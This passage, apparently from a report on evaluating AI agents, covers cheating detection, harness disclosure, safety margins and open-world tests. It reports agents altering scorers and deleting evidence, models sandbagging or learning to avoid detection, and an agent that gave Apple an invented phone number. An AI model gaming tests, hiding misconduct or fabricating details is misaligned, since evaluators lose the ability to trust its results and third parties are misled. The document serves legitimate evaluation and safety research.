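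METR's post on Sol doesn't give an error rate for its detection of cheating, but Kirgis and colleagues report error rates for a related job, the search for faulty τ-Bench tasks described earlier. They checked two models' flags against their own manual review, which they treated as correct. The table also includes an earlier manual review by a team at Amazon.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Share of flags that were right | Share of the 25 faulty tasks found |
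|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| Amazon's human reviewers | 24 | 83% | 80% |

The scanners missed very little but raised many false alarms. The two groups of people disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks, so the "correct" labels are somewhat uncertain.

False alarms would be a much bigger problem if cheating were rare. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks, or 48%. If a scanner for cheating had the same error rates and an agent cheated in 50 of 1,000 runs, the scanner would flag 46 of those runs and 456 honest ones, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct. Cheating may be easier to recognise than a faulty task, but lowering the score for every flagged run without a human check could do more harm than good.

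Reviewers also need to read some of the runs the scanner didn't flag. In another invented example, a scanner flags 60 of 1,000 runs, and reviewers confirm cheating in 45. They read 100 of the other 940, chosen at random, and find one more case. That suggests about nine missed cases among the 940, though with such a small sample the number could be as high as 50. It makes sense to read successful runs first, since cheating in a failed run can't have raised the score.

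The amount of checking needed depends on the purpose. If the evaluator wants to know whether the agent ever left its permitted environment, a few confirmed cases are enough to show that it did, so the scanner should flag anything doubtful. But if the evaluator is correcting a success rate, false alarms and missed cases both distort the result. For either purpose, the evaluator should trust the host machine's records over a transcript when the two disagree.

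Using a scanner may only move the problem, since somebody now has to evaluate the scanner. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising one kind of behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They also expect careful reading of a few logs to be worth more than paying for extra runs. Both claims are plausible, but the false alarms on τ-Bench show that recognising the behaviour is still not easy.

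### Whether changing the test is evidence of capability

An agent that finds a weakness its evaluators overlooked has achieved something, and understanding unfamiliar software well enough to exploit it can take real skill. Kirgis and colleagues call this argument "a win is a win", and it holds that evaluators should not dictate how an agent succeeds. The argument is strongest in tests of hacking, where finding a hole in the evaluation software is close to the ability the test is supposed to measure. An evaluator who recorded such a run only as a failure could miss a dangerous capability.

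Kirgis and colleagues disagree. They argue that a benchmark is meant to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in the environment. Copying a total, for example, would no longer work if one file were moved. They accept that cheating shows some capability, possibly an important one, but not the one the benchmark's designers set out to measure.

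If an agent passes a 16-hour task by using a shortcut that a skilled person could find in 20 minutes, the run is evidence of ability on a 20-minute task. Counting it as a 16-hour success when estimating a time horizon credits the agent with work it didn't do. This is a good reason not to read the 270-hour figure as a measure of how much work Sol can do. A shortcut may also be harder to find than the legitimate solution, in which case the task's length understates the ability the agent showed.

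Cheating also shows what an agent is inclined to do, as distinct from what it can do. Because Sol's cheating was fairly obvious, and OpenAI itself had detected and reported incidents of misbehaviour, METR thinks that more worrying tendencies would probably have come to light too. If a future model cheated much less, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A low cheating count therefore needs supporting evidence, such as a check that the scanner can catch known examples.

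Both sides have a point, and a single success rate can't reflect both, so evaluators should report changes to the test separately from task success. The success rate should come from runs with the known shortcuts closed. If that isn't possible, evaluators can give the results under all three rules. Alongside the success rate, they should report how many runs involved each kind of change. They should also include the prompt and harness, since these affect how often a model cheats.

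The count should also distinguish minor cases from serious ones. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents, including cheating in METR's own evaluations, by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and by what it did to avoid detection. An agent that reads the expected total in a forgotten folder and says so in its answer would rate low on both. One that alters the scorer and deletes the evidence would rate high on both, even if both agents got the same score.

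## Reporting the result and allowing for tools not yet built

A reader can't tell from a success rate and a count of incidents whether the agent had a shell, how many attempts it got or which version of the model ran. Published research often omits such basic details. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Of the papers available in full, only 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation. Among those that tested reasoning models, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on or off.

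The missing dates made even the audit's own result less certain. Gringras and Salahshoor compared each paper's models with the best model available at the time of testing, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points when they estimated the missing dates, but 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model listed in the index. Authors who state their dates may also choose newer models, so the estimated dates may not explain the whole difference.

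### A filled-in report

The next table is a report on the till test, with invented results. It continues the earlier example in which the agent succeeded in seven of ten attempts with a shell.

| Item | Entry for the till test | What a reader couldn't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question and date | What could a determined user with an ordinary computer get from the model? 5 October 2026 | Whether the setup suits the purpose, and how old the result is |
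| Model | Model M, version of 15 September 2026, high reasoning effort | Which model the score describes |
| Harness and prompts | A simple loop, version 1.4; all prompts attached, including one sentence that permits saved scripts | Whether hints or encouragement helped |
| Starting tools | Bash and Python; no saved scripts | What the agent had to build |
| Rights to write and install | Working folder writable, original files read-only; packages from a mirror dated 1 October | Which tools it could have built or found |
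| Network | The package mirror only | Whether it could have looked up an answer |
| Memory | Full conversation within an attempt; nothing carried over between attempts | Whether the attempts are independent |
| Budget | 500,000 tokens per attempt, counting the whole prompt at every step; the agent saw what remained; no sub-agents | Whether building a tool could pay off |
| Attempts | Ten, all reported, none rerun | Whether the score is an average or the best of several |
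| Tools built | Nine attempts saved a decoder; four decoders passed all 20 hidden files | Whether the tools work on other files |
| Alterations found | Six attempts installed packages; one tried to reach an outside address and the gateway blocked it; a person read all ten transcripts and found no shortcuts | Whether the successes are genuine |
| Scoring rule | Exact total, to the cent; a copied total would count as a failure | How disputed runs affect the score |
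| Result | 7 of 10 with the shell (95% interval 35% to 93%); 0 of 10 with the two fixed tools (0% to 31%) | How much could be luck |

The report has to include the full prompts because a few sentences about tools can change the result a great deal, as GPT-5-Nano's 30-point fall showed. The evaluator can keep the test files private, since later models might train on the answers if the files were published.

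The interval of 35% to 93% accounts for chance variation between attempts at one file format, but not for differences between formats, so the test doesn't support the much broader claim that "Model M can decode undocumented files 70% of the time."

### Two proposals for disclosing the harness

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark submission include a Harness Card with seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Execution covers the sandbox, file and network access, and limits on steps and time. Scheduling covers retries and stopping rules, and governance covers permissions and human approval.

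Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components that cover mostly the same features, but they make standing instructions and sandboxing separate components. Their main addition is a record of how the harness changes. It should cover what ships in a release, which parts may change, the configuration at the start of a run, any material changes during the run, and the configuration and outcome at the end. A change is material if it affects one of the eight components, the model paired with the harness, or the ability to keep and undo changes. The entry for each change should give the old and new values, who or what requested it, who authorised it, how long it lasted and whether it was reversed.

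An agent that saves a decoder has added to its own tools, which Gertler and colleagues' definition would arguably count as a material change, but a Harness Card filled in before the run would list only a shell.

Gertler and colleagues describe what to record but not how to design comparisons between models. Zhang and colleagues accept a comparison only if all the models run in one specified harness or the evaluator varies the harness deliberately. The smallest design that varies the harness runs two models in each of two harnesses, with the tasks, settings and stopping rules held constant. The four scores show whether changing the harness helps both models equally, which a single pair of scores can't show.

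Neither proposal has a field for the number of attempts at each task or for how runs in which the agent cheated were treated. The Harness Card's minimum fields also omit the wording of the prompts. Gertler and colleagues ask for the sources of standing instructions, but would let a company keep private prompts out of the public version if authorised auditors could still check them.

Filling in a card properly is hard. Zhang and colleagues' example lists the tools only as "task-relevant tools" and doesn't mention network access, although their minimum fields include both. Gertler and colleagues' example is based on the documentation for Claude Code, which doesn't produce any of the three run-level records by itself, so an evaluator would have to build software to produce them.

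For the till test, a Harness Card plus the extra rows in the table would be enough, because the agent can't edit its harness and loses its scripts after each attempt. For an agent that keeps its tools or rewrites its harness, the start, change and end records are worth making, because without them nobody can tell which version of the agent produced the score.

### Why a score needs a safety margin

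Even a complete report covers only the tools that existed on the test date. If somebody publishes a good program next month for working out binary formats, Model M could install it and might then succeed in all ten attempts, although the model has not changed. A better harness or a library that the agent builds for itself can have the same effect.

A safety margin allows for this by treating the model as somewhat more capable than the test showed. METR made an early attempt to estimate how large the margin should be in its 2024 report on GPT-4. The study used 195 tasks in 12 groups, including repairing servers, writing web services and running a small machine-learning experiment. Questions and estimation problems made up more than half of the total weight. METR tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 as it was after pretraining (the first stage of training on large amounts of text), and two versions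 of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further.

In the simplest harness, raw GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks (plus or minus 2 points) and the June 2023 version on 30% (plus or minus 6). That improvement was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate harness. METR's work on the harness then raised the score from 30% to 38%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained the model competently for such work, but still expected substantial room for improvement.

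Eight points would be a poor choice of margin for tool-making. Even the simplest harness had a shell, so the study didn't measure the value of adding one. METR had also picked tasks that it expected to show differences between these agents, which may have exaggerated the gain, while its limited access to the model may have reduced it. And a margin should cover a plausible bad case rather than the average one. If the two intervals are independent, the gain is 8 points plus or minus about 8.5, so a cautious evaluator would allow about 16 points even for these agents and tasks. (Comparing the results task by task would probably narrow that range.)

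### Measuring improvements in training compute

A gain of eight points on METR's tasks is hard to compare with a gain on another benchmark. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into a common unit, the amount of computation used to train a model. Suppose a model trained with computation *C* reaches a higher score after someone gives it a new tool. If a model without the tool would need computation *C′* to reach the same score, then

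compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

One of their examples is Toolformer, a fairly small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training computation at least 20-fold. Davidson and colleagues mostly give lower limits like this one, because they relied on published results instead of running experiments.

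| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use five tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some benchmarks | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Training a model to use a web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on one benchmark | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
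| Running a model as an agent that learns from mistakes | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Rating 100 answers and submitting the best | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

These costs are the most worrying part of the paper. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but many more can afford 0.1% of the cost, so a developer can't assume it will discover the next improvement itself. Suppose a developer sets a margin that covers a model trained with four times as much computation. A new tool with a gain of 5 would exceed that margin, at least on the tasks it helps with, without anyone training a new model.

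The large gains are consistent with METR's modest gain of eight points, because Davidson and colleagues count training a model to follow instructions as an improvement, whereas METR's gain came on top of OpenAI's training. Most of the large gains are also limited to certain kinds of task. A calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic but does little for planning. The figures are a poor guide to how much improvement is still available in 2026, because developers now build reasoning and tool use into their models. People made all the tools in the table, so it gives no estimate of the gains from tools that agents make.

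### Margins in current use

Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means starting protective measures at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. At least one developer has adopted the term. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' safety policies, quotes the developer's statement that it may test more often or adjust its alert threshold if progress makes the buffer inadequate. The assessment gave this policy only 25% for its treatment of later improvements and asked for more detail on the enhancements tested and the forecasts behind the buffer. The developer's promise to adjust the buffer is useful, but outsiders can't check it without knowing the buffer's size.

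Evaluators may report that a result could understate an agent's ability without estimating by how much. Starace notes that METR's paper on time horizons treats its numbers as reasonable lower bounds and acknowledges that proper elicitation can make a very large difference. If a score of 30% is a lower bound, the true figure could be 32% or 80%.

An evaluator can set a better margin by using the second-team check described earlier. If another team raises the score by six points in a week, a margin of less than six points would be hard to defend. The check measures only what people can add with today's methods, so the evaluator still has to allow for later methods.

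### When a test can set an upper limit

An evaluator can show that a model can do something by getting it to do it once. Some safety decisions instead require a reason to believe that the model can't do more than a certain amount. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what would have to be true for a test to support that belief, and distinguishes two ways a test could fall short.

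People might get more out of the model than the evaluator did. To rule this out, the evaluator uses a red team, a group that plays the attacker. If the red team has more skill, time and money than any likely attacker and fails, a real attacker would probably fail too. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone.

The model might also do better in use than in the test. The most worrying reason would be that it deliberately performed badly in the test. The evaluator then has to argue either that the model is unlikely to do this or that further training on similar tasks would remove the behaviour. A more ordinary reason is that people may not know the model's best strategy. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. An evaluator who trains a model to build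 tools the way a programmer does could miss a method that suits the model better.

Both arguments assume that the model and its surroundings stay the same. Better harnesses weaken the first argument in particular. A red team that fails in October hasn't tested a harness published in January, and an attacker who downloads that harness needs no extra skill. A company can't hire a red team that outperforms the whole research community. This is a convincing objection to treating any single test as a lasting upper limit.

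Redwood Research's answer is to forecast improvements and repeat the test as methods improve. The red team can read the same publications as the attackers, so it can keep its advantage. The developer also has to keep control of the model, so that it can respond if a later test shows a problem. Under those conditions, a result plus a margin can be good enough until the next test. A simple version of the calculation is

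highest acceptable score = danger level − elicitation gap − monthly improvement × (months between tests + months to respond)

Suppose the danger level is 50%, the evaluator allows 10 points for imperfect elicitation, and new harnesses add three points a month to a model's score. With a test every three months and one month to respond, the score could rise 12 points, so the highest acceptable score is 50 − 10 − 12, or 28%. A model that scored 20% could stay in use until the next test. With a test every six months, the limit falls to 19%, and that model would need stronger safeguards immediately.

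The monthly improvement is the hardest number to estimate. An evaluator can keep an older model available and run it on the same tasks in each new harness, so that any lasting rise in its score comes from the harness. These results would still be a weak guide to sudden jumps, such as the 36 points or more that one adapter added to GPT-6 Astra's score. The evaluator should therefore also repeat the test when an important new harness or tool appears, without waiting for the next scheduled test.

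This approach works much worse for models whose weights are public or stolen. The developer can't withdraw such a model after a bad result, so the margin would have to cover every improvement for as long as people use it, and nobody has a sound way to estimate that.

### Open-world evaluations

Repeating a benchmark also won't reveal an ability that its tasks never call for. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends supplementing benchmarks with a few long, realistic tasks. People can help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, and researchers read its logs closely instead of relying on a success rate. Because there are few tasks, an evaluator can spend far more on each one. One project the paper surveys spent about $20,000 having Claude build a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions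 a computer can run. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, but when its own code reached around 100,000 lines, fixing one fault tended to break something else.

For their own first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, on a virtual Mac with email, code-hosting and developer accounts. They used two dry runs that stopped before submission to find faults in the setup.

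The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of its login details. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied.

Partway through the wait, the agent began passing these checks to sub-agents and keeping shorter memory files, without being told to. The running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400. Whether a long job is affordable can depend on the agent's ability to reorganise its own work, and a pass-or-fail score wouldn't show that ability.

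Kapoor and colleagues discovered only in a later review of the logs that the agent had also given Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one, and they now recommend automated monitoring during the run. Apple's approval was also a lenient test, since the app has a sound switch that does nothing and a store screenshot with formatting errors.

The main drawback is that the test is hard to repeat. Apple's forms and reviewers may change, and so does the information online, so an agent given the same task a year later would face different conditions. Publishing the logs lets others check the analysis but not recreate the run. With so few runs, luck can also affect the results more than the difference between two agents does. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, using a one-sided 95% limit. Human help makes it even harder to tell how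 much the agent contributed to a success.

Kapoor and colleagues say they aim to find the upper bound of what agents can do, but this differs from the upper limit that Redwood Research discusses. The app shows that an agent could do at least this much with some help. If the agent had failed, it might still have succeeded with a better harness. An open-world evaluation can therefore show that a safety margin was too small, but a failed run is weak evidence that the margin is large enough.
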